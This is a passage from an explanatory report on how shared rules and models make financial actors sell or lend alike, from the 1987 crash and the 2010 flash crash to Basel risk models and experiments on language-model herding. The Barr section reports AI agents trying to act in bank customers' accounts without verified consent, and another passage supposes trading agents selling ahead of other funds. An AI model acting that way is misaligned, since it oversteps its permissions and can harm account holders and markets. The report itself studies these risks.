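The survey counts investors rather than money, so it can't show that stop-loss selling was larger than portfolio insurance selling, and the Brady report's figures show that a handful of portfolio insurers sold billions. But Shiller's point matters for measurement, because a regulator who adds up the money in one named strategy may miss other investors who would react the same way. Portfolio insurers very probably made the US market fall faster and further, but nobody has established by how much.

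### Selling that others recognise as mechanical

Portfolio insurers' selling may have done more harm because other investors did not know it was hedging. In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) model a market in which investors use prices to guess what others know, and find that prices can crash even with little hedging.

For example, an investor thinks a share is worth $100, or $80 if there is unreleased bad news. Heavy selling then pushes the price down to $95. If the investor sees a 50% chance that the sellers know of bad news, he values the share at $90 and won't buy at $95. If he knows that the sellers are insurers following a formula, he still values it at $100 and is happy to buy. When sellers' motives are hidden, the price therefore has to fall further to attract buyers. That fall triggers more insurance selling, which other investors again mistake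 for a sign of bad news.

*Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* reports the model's result that portfolio insurance on just 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if nobody knew what the insurers intended to do. This figure is theoretical and depends on what investors are assumed to know. Leland helped invent portfolio insurance, and the argument favours disclosing the strategy over restricting it.

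Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992), in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*, apply similar reasoning to the boom before the crash. Portfolio insurers buy when prices rise, and traders who underestimate this buying mistake it for a sign of good news and push prices too high. As they learn how much of the buying was mechanical, prices fall. On this view, traders need to know how much money follows the strategy, not just that it exists. Kyle and Obizhaeva point out that estimates of insured assets were available before the crash, which counts somewhat against the theory, though traders may have ignored or doubted them.

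The economist Merton Miller thought portfolio insurers might have attracted buyers sooner by announcing their sales in advance. But traders who know about a forced sale can sell ahead of it, as some did in 1987. *Predatory Trading* cites the Brady report as evidence that such behaviour contributed to the crash. Advance notice probably works best when it reaches everyone at once and enough of them have money to buy. If only a few traders can work out who must sell, they have more to gain by selling first.

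### August 2007: losses at quantitative funds

In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short those rated poorly, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. A fund with equal amounts on each side is largely protected from a rise or fall in the whole market, but it loses money when the shares it bought do worse than the shares it sold.

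A fund can lose money because a similar fund closes its positions. Suppose two funds have each bought $100 million of one group of shares and sold short $100 million of another, using $25 million of their own money. One of them has to liquidate, so it sells the first group and buys back the second. If those trades push the first group down 3% and the second up 3%, the other fund loses $6 million, almost a quarter of its own money. It may then have to cut its positions as well. The overall index might hardly move, so a regulator who watched only the index could miss the problem.

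Outsiders could not see what the funds held, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007*, combined hedge-fund return data with a simulation of one long/short strategy. They proposed that someone had rapidly liquidated one or more large portfolios, and that the resulting price changes hurt funds with similar holdings. They thought the selling was probably forced because it was so fast and moved prices so much. A multi-strategy fund or a bank's own trading desk might have needed cash to meet a margin call or decided to reduce its risk.

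In a later study of the same name, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated long/short portfolios based on five standard ways of ranking shares, including book-to-market, which compares a company's accounting value with its market price, and earnings momentum, which favours companies whose profits have been improving. The simulations contained none of the real funds' private information or mistakes, so if they lost money when the funds did, the cause was probably something that affected the shared approach.

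Khandani and Lo also simulated a market-making strategy. Market makers typically buy shares that have just fallen and sell shares that have just risen, profiting when prices reverse. The simulated strategy was profitable before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it, as one would expect if forced trades kept pushing prices in the same direction. Khandani and Lo infer that firms across the market were reducing their positions and that market makers suddenly began withdrawing money on 8 August.

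The intraday pattern is the most specific evidence. Khandani and Lo identify a small liquidation on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. Both started among financial companies and in positions based on book-to-market and earnings momentum. The sharp starts and stops look more like a few large portfolios being sold on a schedule than many investors slowly changing their minds.

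This evidence is indirect because Khandani and Lo have no record of who sold or how much, and they describe their explanation as a conjecture. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their study because the size of the sales is unknown. The simulated portfolios indicate that the trouble began in July and continued until the end of the year, so one week of forced selling can't fully explain it.

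### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors feared that Greece would default. The main indices were down more than 4% for the day before they fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Staff of the CFTC and the SEC released their main findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their official investigations.

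At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was hedging shares it already owned, according to the findings quoted by TraderPlanet. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

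Trading volume can be high even when there are few lasting buyers. The program sold at 9% of volume, so if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If short-term traders passed those 900 contracts back and forth, volume would rise and the program would sell faster, even without a lasting buyer. Selling 75,000 contracts at that rate requires total trading of about 833,000 contracts, or roughly 40% of a normal day's volume, yet the program finished in about 20 minutes. CNNMoney (2010) reports that investigators found that high-frequency traders and others absorbed the first sales, and that the program then increased its orders as volume rose.

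Between 2:40 and 2:45 p.m., the futures fell 5.1%. An automatic rule stopped futures trading for five seconds, and over the next ten minutes the price rose by about 5%. Meanwhile, the shortage of buyers had spread to individual shares. The investigators counted more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

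The program kept selling under the same rule until 2:51 p.m., while prices fell and during much of the recovery. Prices recovered despite this selling because other traders had become willing to buy.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Some commentators thought the order was too small to have caused the crash and blamed high-frequency traders for refusing to buy. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) tested part of this claim with records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three previous days. They found that the most active firms that bought and sold within the day, without any formal duty to keep the market going, did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

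The firms' normal behavior may not have been enough to stabilize the market. A firm that buys 100 contracts and resells them within seconds can serve a buyer and a seller who arrive a few seconds apart, but it can't hold a $4 billion position until long-term investors return. A regulator who checked only whether each firm was following its usual strategy might find nothing wrong. The records cover only futures, so they don't show how traders behaved in the individual shares where the most extreme prices occurred.

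The official account also has trouble explaining the size of the fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva predict that a sale of 75,000 contracts would lower prices by 0.6%, or at most 2.9% under other assumptions, but prices actually fell by 5.1%. They suggest that the fall was larger because the sale was so fast. Two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours, about fifteen times as long. If temporary price impact rises in proportion to speed, the predicted fall becomes about 9%. This adjustment makes the crash easier to understand, but the estimate is too high, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

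In *Crash Cart* (2010), the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton does not read the findings as blaming one order. He writes that traders were already nervous, buyers were scarce, and arbitrageurs spread the disruption to other trading venues within minutes. The order probably triggered the crash, but it might have attracted little attention on a calmer day or at a slower pace.

### What carries over to AI agents

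*Leverage forced asset sales and market stability*, a paper for the UK government, says that forced selling can destabilise markets whatever the speed of trading. Much of the danger in these episodes likewise had little to do with the technology. The quantitative funds of 2007 did not need to share software to hold overlapping positions. If AI agents had similar loss limits, those limits could force sales much as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

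A regulator could not tell from the number of AI agents or their suppliers how much the agents would have to sell after a 10% fall in prices. The size of potential sales was also unclear in 1987, when even the official estimate of assets covered by portfolio insurance ranged from $60 billion to $90 billion. Buyers need as much attention as sellers, because prices in 2010 recovered while the sale was still going on. If a stress test modelled only the agents under pressure to sell, regulators would have to guess when others would start buying.

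The main difference between AI agents and the earlier programs is that the agents have no fixed formula. Anyone who knew the portfolio insurers' rule could work out roughly how much they would sell at each price. A tester has to run an AI agent through many scenarios to learn how it would respond, and the answer may change when the firm edits the agent's instructions or the supplier updates the model. This flexibility could help if an agent told to hedge a portfolio detected that buyers were scarce and sold more slowly, which the 2010 program was not designed to do. But the agent might equally predict that other funds were about to sell and try to sell first.

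It also makes Gennotte and Leland's remedy, announcing sales in advance, harder to use. A portfolio insurer could announce next week's sales at each price because its model had already determined them, but a firm whose agent decides as it goes has no such schedule to publish. Other traders, or their agents, would also find it harder to tell whether a sale reflected news or a risk limit. Firms could still disclose the fixed limits that force an agent to sell.

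AI agents with permission to trade would also be less likely to fall behind on their sales than the portfolio insurers were in 1987. By the Friday before the crash, the insurers had made less than a third of the sales that their models required. With less delay, more of the selling would come at once, but other traders would have less of a backlog to exploit.

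## Evidence from banks: shared risk models, lending models and deposits

Banks have used similar methods to measure risk for almost thirty years, long enough for researchers to check whether this made them behave alike. The rules that spread these methods let banks use different models, so banks are a useful comparison for AI agents that share some components but not all.

### How banks' own models came to set their capital

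The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, writes the international standards for bank capital. Its first agreement, in 1988, used fixed risk weights, so a bank needed at least £8 of capital for a £100 company loan whether the borrower was a sound multinational or a struggling shop.

Banks objected that they already measured these differences, and the committee let them use their own models, in two steps. From 1998, a bank could use its own VaR model to set capital for its trading book, the securities and derivatives held for short-term trading. The model had to estimate the ten-day loss that the bank would exceed only 1% of the time, but the bank could choose the method. Capital generally had to equal at least three times the average VaR of the previous 60 trading days. If losses exceeded the one-day VaR on more than four days in a year, the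 multiplier rose, to a maximum of four.

The second step, the 2004 Basel II agreement, extended the idea to loans. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula common to all banks turns those estimates into a capital charge. When a recession makes borrowers look riskier, the charge rises.

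### How VaR limits can make banks sell together

Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of shares whose price typically moves 1% a day. If returns follow a bell curve, its one-day VaR at the 99% level is 2.33 × 1% × $10 billion, or about $233 million, just inside a limit of $250 million. If daily volatility rises to 1.5%, VaR rises to $349 million, and the bank has to sell about $2.8 billion of shares to get back to the limit. Ten such banks would sell $28 billion. Their sales would lower prices and raise volatility again, and if volatility reached 2%, each bank would have to sell another $1.8 billion.

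Danielsson, Shin and several co-authors warned of this loop in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). A VaR model treats volatility as external to banks, although banks' own actions cause part of it. Danielsson and Shin later compared the problem to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians changed their steps in response to the sway, and because they were all responding to the same movement, they made it worse. They were not copying one another, so in the terms used here it was a common response. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand simulated a market in *The Impact of Risk Regulation on Price Dynamics* (2004) and found that VaR constraints made the effects of a shock larger and longer-lasting.

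The capital rule reacts too slowly to force sales within a day. If average VaR is $100 million, the capital charge is $300 million. If VaR doubles overnight, the 60-day average rises to only $101.7 million the next day, and the charge to $305 million. The charge takes about three months to double. But a trading desk's internal limit usually applies to today's VaR. If common rules made banks sell together in a fast crisis, they probably did so by spreading the use of VaR as a management tool.

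Adrian and Shin (2014) offer some support for this in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*. They found that large US banks and securities firms reduced their leverage when VaR per dollar of assets rose, and kept total VaR fairly steady relative to their own capital, even through the 2008 crisis. Firms following a VaR limit would behave this way, but so would firms whose lenders became nervous and demanded more collateral, so the pattern does not prove that the limit was the cause.

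### Did banks' trading results move together?

If VaR had pushed banks into the same positions, they should have made and lost money at the same times. Jorion (2005), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, looked for this pattern in large US commercial banks' quarterly trading revenues and VaR-based capital charges. He found a fair amount of diversification across banks and across each bank's business lines, and no sign that the capital rules had made trading more volatile.

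Quarterly figures can hide large losses within a single week, but daily figures gave a similar picture. *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) used confidential daily results for six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks' profits and losses were only weakly correlated, and their VaR figures did not consistently move together. In a later study of six large dealers, the same researchers found that the banks differed in their exposure to share prices, exchange rates and credit, but not to interest rates.

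These findings are evidence against the strong version of the argument, in which a shared rule gives everyone the same portfolio, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that banks sell together under stress. Average correlations mostly describe ordinary days, and in Berkowitz and O'Brien's data the losses that exceeded VaR clustered between August and October 1998, when Russia's default and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management disrupted markets. Trading revenue also includes the fees and spreads a bank earns from its customers, which can grow in a volatile market and mask losses on the bank's own positions.

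### Identical portfolios, different answers

In 2013 the Basel Committee tested the models directly by giving large international banks the same hypothetical portfolios. For one diversified trading portfolio, the banks' models implied capital ranging from about €13 million to €34 million. In a parallel exercise on loans to governments, banks and companies, 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. Differences between their estimates could move some banks' capital ratios as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, although 22 of the 32 stayed within one point.

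The banks in the loan exercise ranked borrowers by risk in much the same order but disagreed about how risky those borrowers were. A regulator worried about synchronisation should care about the similar rankings at least as much as the disagreement, because banks that rank borrowers alike will tend to drop the same ones when they cut back on lending.

A wide range of capital figures also does not show that banks would react differently to a shock, because the trading exercise compared levels of risk at a given time. If volatility doubled, a bank whose model gives €13 million and another whose model gives €34 million could both see their figures double and start selling the same day.

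Regulators mostly saw the variation as a fault because it let some banks hold less capital for the same risk. In 2017 the committee agreed to limit how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirements. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that models may be too similar. In its theoretical model, total lending becomes more variable as the forecast errors of algorithmic funds become more correlated, so a regulator could increase the danger by publishing a standard risk model or making firms benchmark against one. The financial system may therefore be more stable if banks' risk estimates differ, even though similar estimates are fairer to the banks.

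### German lending after Lehman Brothers failed

The clearest evidence of a common reaction comes from bank loans in Germany. In *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2016) studied these loans after the US investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. German banks were moving to internal ratings gradually, so capital charges rose with estimated risk on some loans but were still fixed on others.

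The study compared loans to the same firm, because firms that borrowed from the more sophisticated banks might have been in worse trouble than others. Capital charges on the model-based loans rose by about half a percentage point, or €5,000 on a loan of €1 million, and banks cut those loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with fixed charges. The effect on firms' total borrowing was even stronger, which suggests many firms could not replace the lost credit elsewhere.

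Each of these banks used its own estimates, but the rule pushed them all in the same direction at the same time. Together with the trading evidence, this suggests that common rules made banks respond to a large shock in the same direction. The rules did not make their portfolios or risk estimates identical, or make their trading results move together from day to day.

Much of the remaining variety was accidental, because banks built their models separately, with their own staff and their own customers' histories. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that AI could remove this variety by first finding the best way to measure risk, so that firms see the same dangers, and then the best way to manage it, so that they take the same action. It points to risk management services that firms buy, such as the asset manager BlackRock's Aladdin system, as one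 place this could happen.

### How correlation multiplies bad loans

The formula inside the internal ratings rules also gives a way to estimate what correlated lending decisions would cost. It builds on work by the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek. Each borrower's fortunes depend partly on one factor that everyone shares, normally the state of the economy, and partly on individual luck. The borrower defaults if the combined score falls below a threshold. For a large group of similar loans, the default rate in a bad year is:

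Bad-case default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)]

*PD* is the average probability of default, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' financial health. Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The 0.999 means that the default rate should exceed the formula's result in only one year in a thousand.

With a 1% default probability, Φ⁻¹(PD) is −2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09. If ρ is 0.12, the expression in brackets is (−2.33 + 0.346 × 3.09) / 0.938, or −1.34, which corresponds to a default rate of 9.0%. If ρ is 0.24, the expression is (−2.33 + 0.490 × 3.09) / 0.872, or −0.93, which corresponds to a default rate of 17.6%. Basel II uses correlations between 0.12 and 0.24 for loans to large companies, and the Basel II formula sets ρ at about 0.19 for a company with a 1% default probability.

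| Correlation between borrowers | Default rate in the median year | Default rate in the one-in-1,000 bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.12 | 0.66% | 9.0% |
| 0.19 | 0.48% | 14.0% |
| 0.24 | 0.38% | 17.6% |

The average default rate is 1% in every row. Higher correlation moves defaults out of ordinary years and into rare, very bad ones, so the median year looks better as the risk grows. A lender that judged its models by a few good years of results could easily mistake the riskiest arrangement for the safest.

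### What a shared lending error would do

Like the economy, an AI agent that approves all of a bank's loans can be a shared factor, because a mistake in how it judges applicants affects every loan. For example, it might put too much trust in a type of income that later proves unreliable. Suppose the economy contributes 0.12 to the correlation between borrowers and the agent's possible mistake contributes another 0.12. If the two are independent, their contributions add up to 0.24, and the bank's bad-case default rate is 17.6% instead of 9.0%.

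Now suppose many banks lend this way. If each bank's agent makes independent mistakes, the mistakes largely cancel out across the banking system, leaving the economy as the only shared factor. The system's bad-case default rate is then 9.0%. If all the banks rely on the same agent, the mistakes don't cancel out, and the rate is 17.6%. On £1 trillion of loans, with banks losing 45% of each defaulted loan, relying on the same agent would raise the bad-case loss from about £41 billion to about £79 billion.

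Each bank's own figure is 17.6% in both cases, so a regulator who tested the banks one at a time would see no difference between a system with many independent lending models and one with a single shared model. This is the same effect as the variance floor in the theory above, in a form that bank regulators already use.

Nobody has measured how much an AI agent's mistakes would add to the correlation, and 0.12 is only an illustration. The formula also leaves out feedback from lenders that cut credit and so cause more defaults. A different kind of shared error would be to underestimate every borrower's risk. If all the agents thought the default probability was 1% when it was really 2%, the bad-case rate at a correlation of 0.12 would be 14.7%. Losses in ordinary years would rise too, which would give lenders a better chance of noticing the mistake early.

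Banks can also err in the same direction without sharing a model. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks using internal ratings systematically understated the risk of their loans, and that banks with more to gain from lower capital requirements understated it more. Agents that firms train or instruct to win business could all become too optimistic for similar reasons.

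### Do shared lending models refuse the same people?

Lending errors can also keep good borrowers from getting credit. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. The share refused by both is 1% if the lenders' mistakes are independent and 10% if they are identical. *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) studies how each lender's choices affect the applicants left for its competitors. According to Nordqvist's *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (2026), the paper's theoretical model shows that similar mistakes can divide a credit market and make some borrowers pay more, even if no lender becomes less accurate.

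Bommasani and colleagues (2022) named this pattern outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measured it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In tests on standard data sets, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted the model to each task. Two banks whose lending agents use the same foundation model might therefore still make quite different mistakes.

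The best evidence from systems in use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applicants whom the screening company pymetrics assessed for different employers. People who applied for 2 to 13 jobs were considerably more likely to get the same result every time than if the results had been independent. Lenders have more shared facts about applicants, such as credit histories, so the hiring figures may not apply to lending.

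Some of this agreement may be justified. If three lenders each refused 20% of applicants and their decisions were independent, 0.8% of applicants would be refused by all three. But if one applicant in ten were clearly unable to repay, and each lender refused 90% of that group and about 12% of everyone else, about 7.5% of applicants would be refused by all three. That is about nine times as many, even though the lenders share no model or data errors. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any estimate of excess agreement depends on what the researcher thinks independent decisions would look like, and on which models and cases the researcher includes.

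Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single shared algorithm raises the risk that some people are rejected everywhere. Raghavan takes the subject seriously, having co-written the proof that firms can do worse by sharing an algorithm. But the paper is about fairness to individuals, and a shared model could be fair to applicants and still give every bank the same bad loans.

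For financial stability, an index should therefore track correlated errors, not just correlated decisions. Kohli attributes one such index, for credit, to Sahoo and Sahoo (2026). It puts the correlation between models' errors on a standard scale. Calculating an index like this requires data on which loans went bad, but a lender can't observe how the applicants it refused would have repaid. A loan can also take years to fail, and the lender may have replaced the model by then.

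### Lenders already share decision systems

Lenders can share models on a large scale without AI agents. Most US mortgage lenders run applications through automated underwriting systems, which assess whether a loan meets a set of standards. The two largest systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) analysed 24.4 million credit decisions by 4,487 lenders in six large states between 2019 and 2023. Each year, the two systems evaluated between 78% and 90% of the applications that went through automated underwriting.

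In 2021, 1,674 institutions used Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system and 1,241 used Freddie Mac's. Of 2,376 lenders with automated underwriting, 53% sent more than 90% of their decisions through a single system, and 36% sent more than 99%. A change to one company's standards could affect well over a thousand lenders at once.

The lenders have a good reason for this, since they want to sell the loans and the buyer sets the terms. The figures show how concentrated lending decisions can become, but not that the concentration caused losses. A regulator can easily find and question Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but would have much more trouble tracing a foundation model used in twenty software vendors' products.

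### A shared menu that changed how much agents borrowed

AI agents may share a decision interface as well as a model. Li (2026), in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, tested whether the order of options on a menu could change the amount of debt in a market. In each market, 15 agents built on three small language models acted as borrowers, not lenders. Over 15 rounds, they could borrow to buy more of a digital token, sell tokens to repay debt, or do nothing.

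Li ran 12 pairs of markets. In one market of each pair, all the agents saw the options in the same order, while in the other the order varied between agents. The order carried no useful information, but the market with the shared order ended with more debt than its partner in all four pairs where that order listed borrowing first, and with less in all four where it listed repayment first. Shared-order markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than those that listed repayment first. If the order had no effect on debt, only 2 of the 8,100 possible ways to assign the orders to the markets would have produced a difference this large.

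Average debt growth was almost identical in the markets with a shared menu and those with mixed menus, but its spread was about twice as wide with a shared menu. The credit formula has the same pattern, in which correlation makes extreme outcomes more likely without changing the average.

A limit on borrowing removed only part of the effect. The market's rules capped new loans at 70% of the value of a borrower's collateral but did not require early repayment. Li estimates that 41% of the difference in attempted borrowing and 93% of the difference in attempted repayment remained after the rules were applied. None of the simulated loans went bad, but when Li applied a hypothetical price fall to the final accounts, losses were about four times as large in the markets that had listed borrowing first.

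One of the three models, Llama, accounted for 86% of the tokens that agents bought on credit, and another, Qwen, never traded. A regulator who only counted the models in use would have missed this concentration. These models are far smaller and weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may be less sensitive to the order of a list. Testers can still check for this sensitivity by reordering a menu, which takes almost no effort.

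### Why lending stress takes months

A shared error in lending agents would take effect gradually, unlike a market crash. A bank can't recall most loans just because its model's risk estimate has changed, so the change affects only new applications and renewals. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and makes £25 billion of new ones each year. If its agents start to refuse a third of the applicants they would have accepted, it lends about £0.7 billion less in the first month, which is under 1% of its outstanding loans. After a year the shortfall is more than £8 billion.

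Lenders also tend to respond by lending less instead of just charging more. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) gives the classic explanation. A higher interest rate drives away careful borrowers first and attracts those who are less likely to repay, so beyond some point a lender does better to refuse some applicants than to raise the rate further. The stress therefore shows up in the number and size of loans, and a regulator who watched only interest rates might miss it.

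The feedback is also slow. A firm that can't renew its loan may run down its cash for several months before it misses a payment, and banks typically wait another 90 days before they record a default. The default then enters the lending agents' data, and the agents become more cautious about similar firms. This delay gives regulators time to act and banks time to draw on capital buffers, but it also lets a lot of bad lending build up before anyone sees a problem. Unused credit limits are an exception, since an agent could cut thousands of customers' card limits overnight.

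### How agents could speed up a deposit run

Depositors can usually demand their money at once and in full. A troubled bank's share price can fall until someone wants to buy, but a £1,000 deposit remains a claim to £1,000 until the bank fails, so a loss of confidence leads to withdrawals rather than a lower price.

Bank customers can already withdraw money very quickly with ordinary apps and telephones. Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $16.7 billion over about ten days before it failed in September 2008. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, customers withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose more than $100 billion the next day. Together, these amounts made up most of its deposits. Many of its customers were technology companies that knew one another and had balances far above the insured limit.

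On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents could make bank runs even faster. *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) describes agents that detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move money without waiting for the customer. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes him as saying this could lead to "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks' usual cash management or for regulators to step in.

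Barr also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts and could not verify that the customers had agreed. This is evidence that agents are reaching bank accounts, but not that they have caused a run. Barr shared the Bank of England's concern about similar models but said that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet common, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The wider financial industry also worries about AI, but often for other reasons. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system, and the concerns it lists are cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint.

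The amount of cash a bank holds depends on assumptions about how quickly customers will withdraw their deposits. The Basel liquidity rules require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. Banks must generally assume that at least 5% of stable, insured household deposits and at least 10% of less stable ones will leave in that period. A bank with £15 billion of stable deposits and £5 billion of less stable ones would therefore plan for £1.25 billion of withdrawals. If AI agents managed a fifth of its deposits and moved them all to a competitor on the same afternoon, the bank would lose £4 billion, more than three times what it had planned to lose in 30 days.

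Nobody in that example has to be afraid. Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to leave a weak bank, but it would not stop their agents from moving money to get a better rate. Agents could also make true panics less likely by spreading large balances across several banks so that insurance covered the full amount. The net effect would depend on the goals customers set and how sensitive the agents were to small differences between banks.

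*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that agents will sweep up consumers' deposits any time soon. A run does not always destroy a bank. *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of more than 3,000 historical runs, which found that weak finances predicted failure better than panic did. Most of those banks had more time than Barr's scenario would allow. A sound bank can usually survive a run by borrowing from the central bank against its loans. But staff have to value the loans and arrange the transfer, and even a few hours would be too long if the money left in minutes.

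## Experiments on whether AI agents decide alike

Past crashes and bank records show how people and fixed formulas behave under shared rules. To learn how language models behave, researchers have mostly had to run experiments. They put models into simple financial games, control the information each one receives, and compare its decisions with those of people or with the choice that is best in theory.

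### A herding game for professionals and AI

In 2009 the economists Cipriani and Guarino published an experiment with 32 people from financial institutions in London. Groups of eight traded an imaginary asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each player saw a private signal, either white (suggesting 100) or blue (suggesting 0), that was right 70% of the time.

The price started at 50. In every round, each player chose one action for a white signal and one for a blue signal. A computer then picked a player, revealed that player's signal and carried out the matching order. Everyone saw the trade, and an automatic market maker adjusted the price.

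Asking players what they would do on each signal shows whether they are herding. A player who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, while one who would buy on either colour after others have bought is following the crowd. Economists call it a cascade when players act the same way whatever their signal.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave four language models nearly the same instructions. They also gave each agent the trading history and its own earlier reasoning. Both economists work in the Federal Reserve System but present the results as their own rather than the Fed's.

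In one of the game's two versions, everybody knows that the asset's value has changed, so the price fully reflects each trade and following one's own signal is always profitable. For example, after a purchase moves the price from 50 to 70, a player with a blue signal should value the asset at 50 and sell, while a player with a white signal should value it at 84 and buy.

In the other version, there is only a 15% chance that any news has occurred. The market maker can't tell whether it has, so the same purchase moves the price only to 54. Players with a signal know that there is news, and they can learn more from earlier trades than the price reflects. After several purchases, buying is profitable even on a blue signal.

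The table shows how often people and AI agents made each kind of decision. The split between following and opposing the crowd comes from a later version of the study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). The remaining decisions were errors or cascades when purchases and sales were evenly balanced.

| Decision | People, certain news | AI, certain news | People, uncertain news | AI, uncertain news | AI told when herding pays, uncertain news |
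|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal for both colours | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Followed one colour, did not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Followed the crowd whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Opposed the crowd whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 7% |
| Did not trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The AI agents followed their own signals more often than people did, and cascades were rarer. But even the professionals herded in only 5–6% of decisions, so the models could not herd much less. A good part of the gap between people and the AI agents comes from people who declined to trade regardless of what they saw.

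The 61% is also an average of four models that behaved very differently. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than the human participants.

### Why the models did not herd

The models decided independently largely because they mistakenly ignored what earlier trades revealed. In one session with uncertain news, players had made four purchases and one sale, and the price was 62. From its blue signal alone, Claude 3.7 calculated a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so it valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 on average even with a blue signal, so selling at 62 meant an expected loss of 21.

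The same shortcut explains why some agents opposed the crowd. An agent that always values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one will buy after either signal once the price drops below 30. Such buying would help if panic had pushed the price too low, but in this game the low price was justified, so the buyers could expect to lose money.

Because a firm would want its trading agent to avoid these losses, Hansen and Lee ran a version in which they told the agents when following the crowd would be profitable. Herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Opportunities to profit by following the crowd also rose, from 37% of decisions to 82%, presumably because each agent that followed the crowd made the trading history more one-sided for the next.

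The agents' decisions hardly changed when Hansen and Lee instructed them to act as professional traders trained to maximise profits. The agents needed to know when herding was profitable, and in a real market nobody could reliably tell them. A more capable model might infer this without being told. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the models firms use now may herd more.

### Investors who must guess what others will do

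In a run, each investor has to guess what the others are about to do, rather than learn from trades already made, as players do in the herding game. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies this problem with a fund of 50 investors, 30 of whom are AI agents free to leave.

An investor who redeems, or cashes in, a share receives 1 immediately. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If *W* investors redeem, each of the others eventually receives:

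Payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves but only 0.79 if the other 29 agents leave. For any θ between 0.5 and about 0.76, it makes sense for an agent to do what the others do. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

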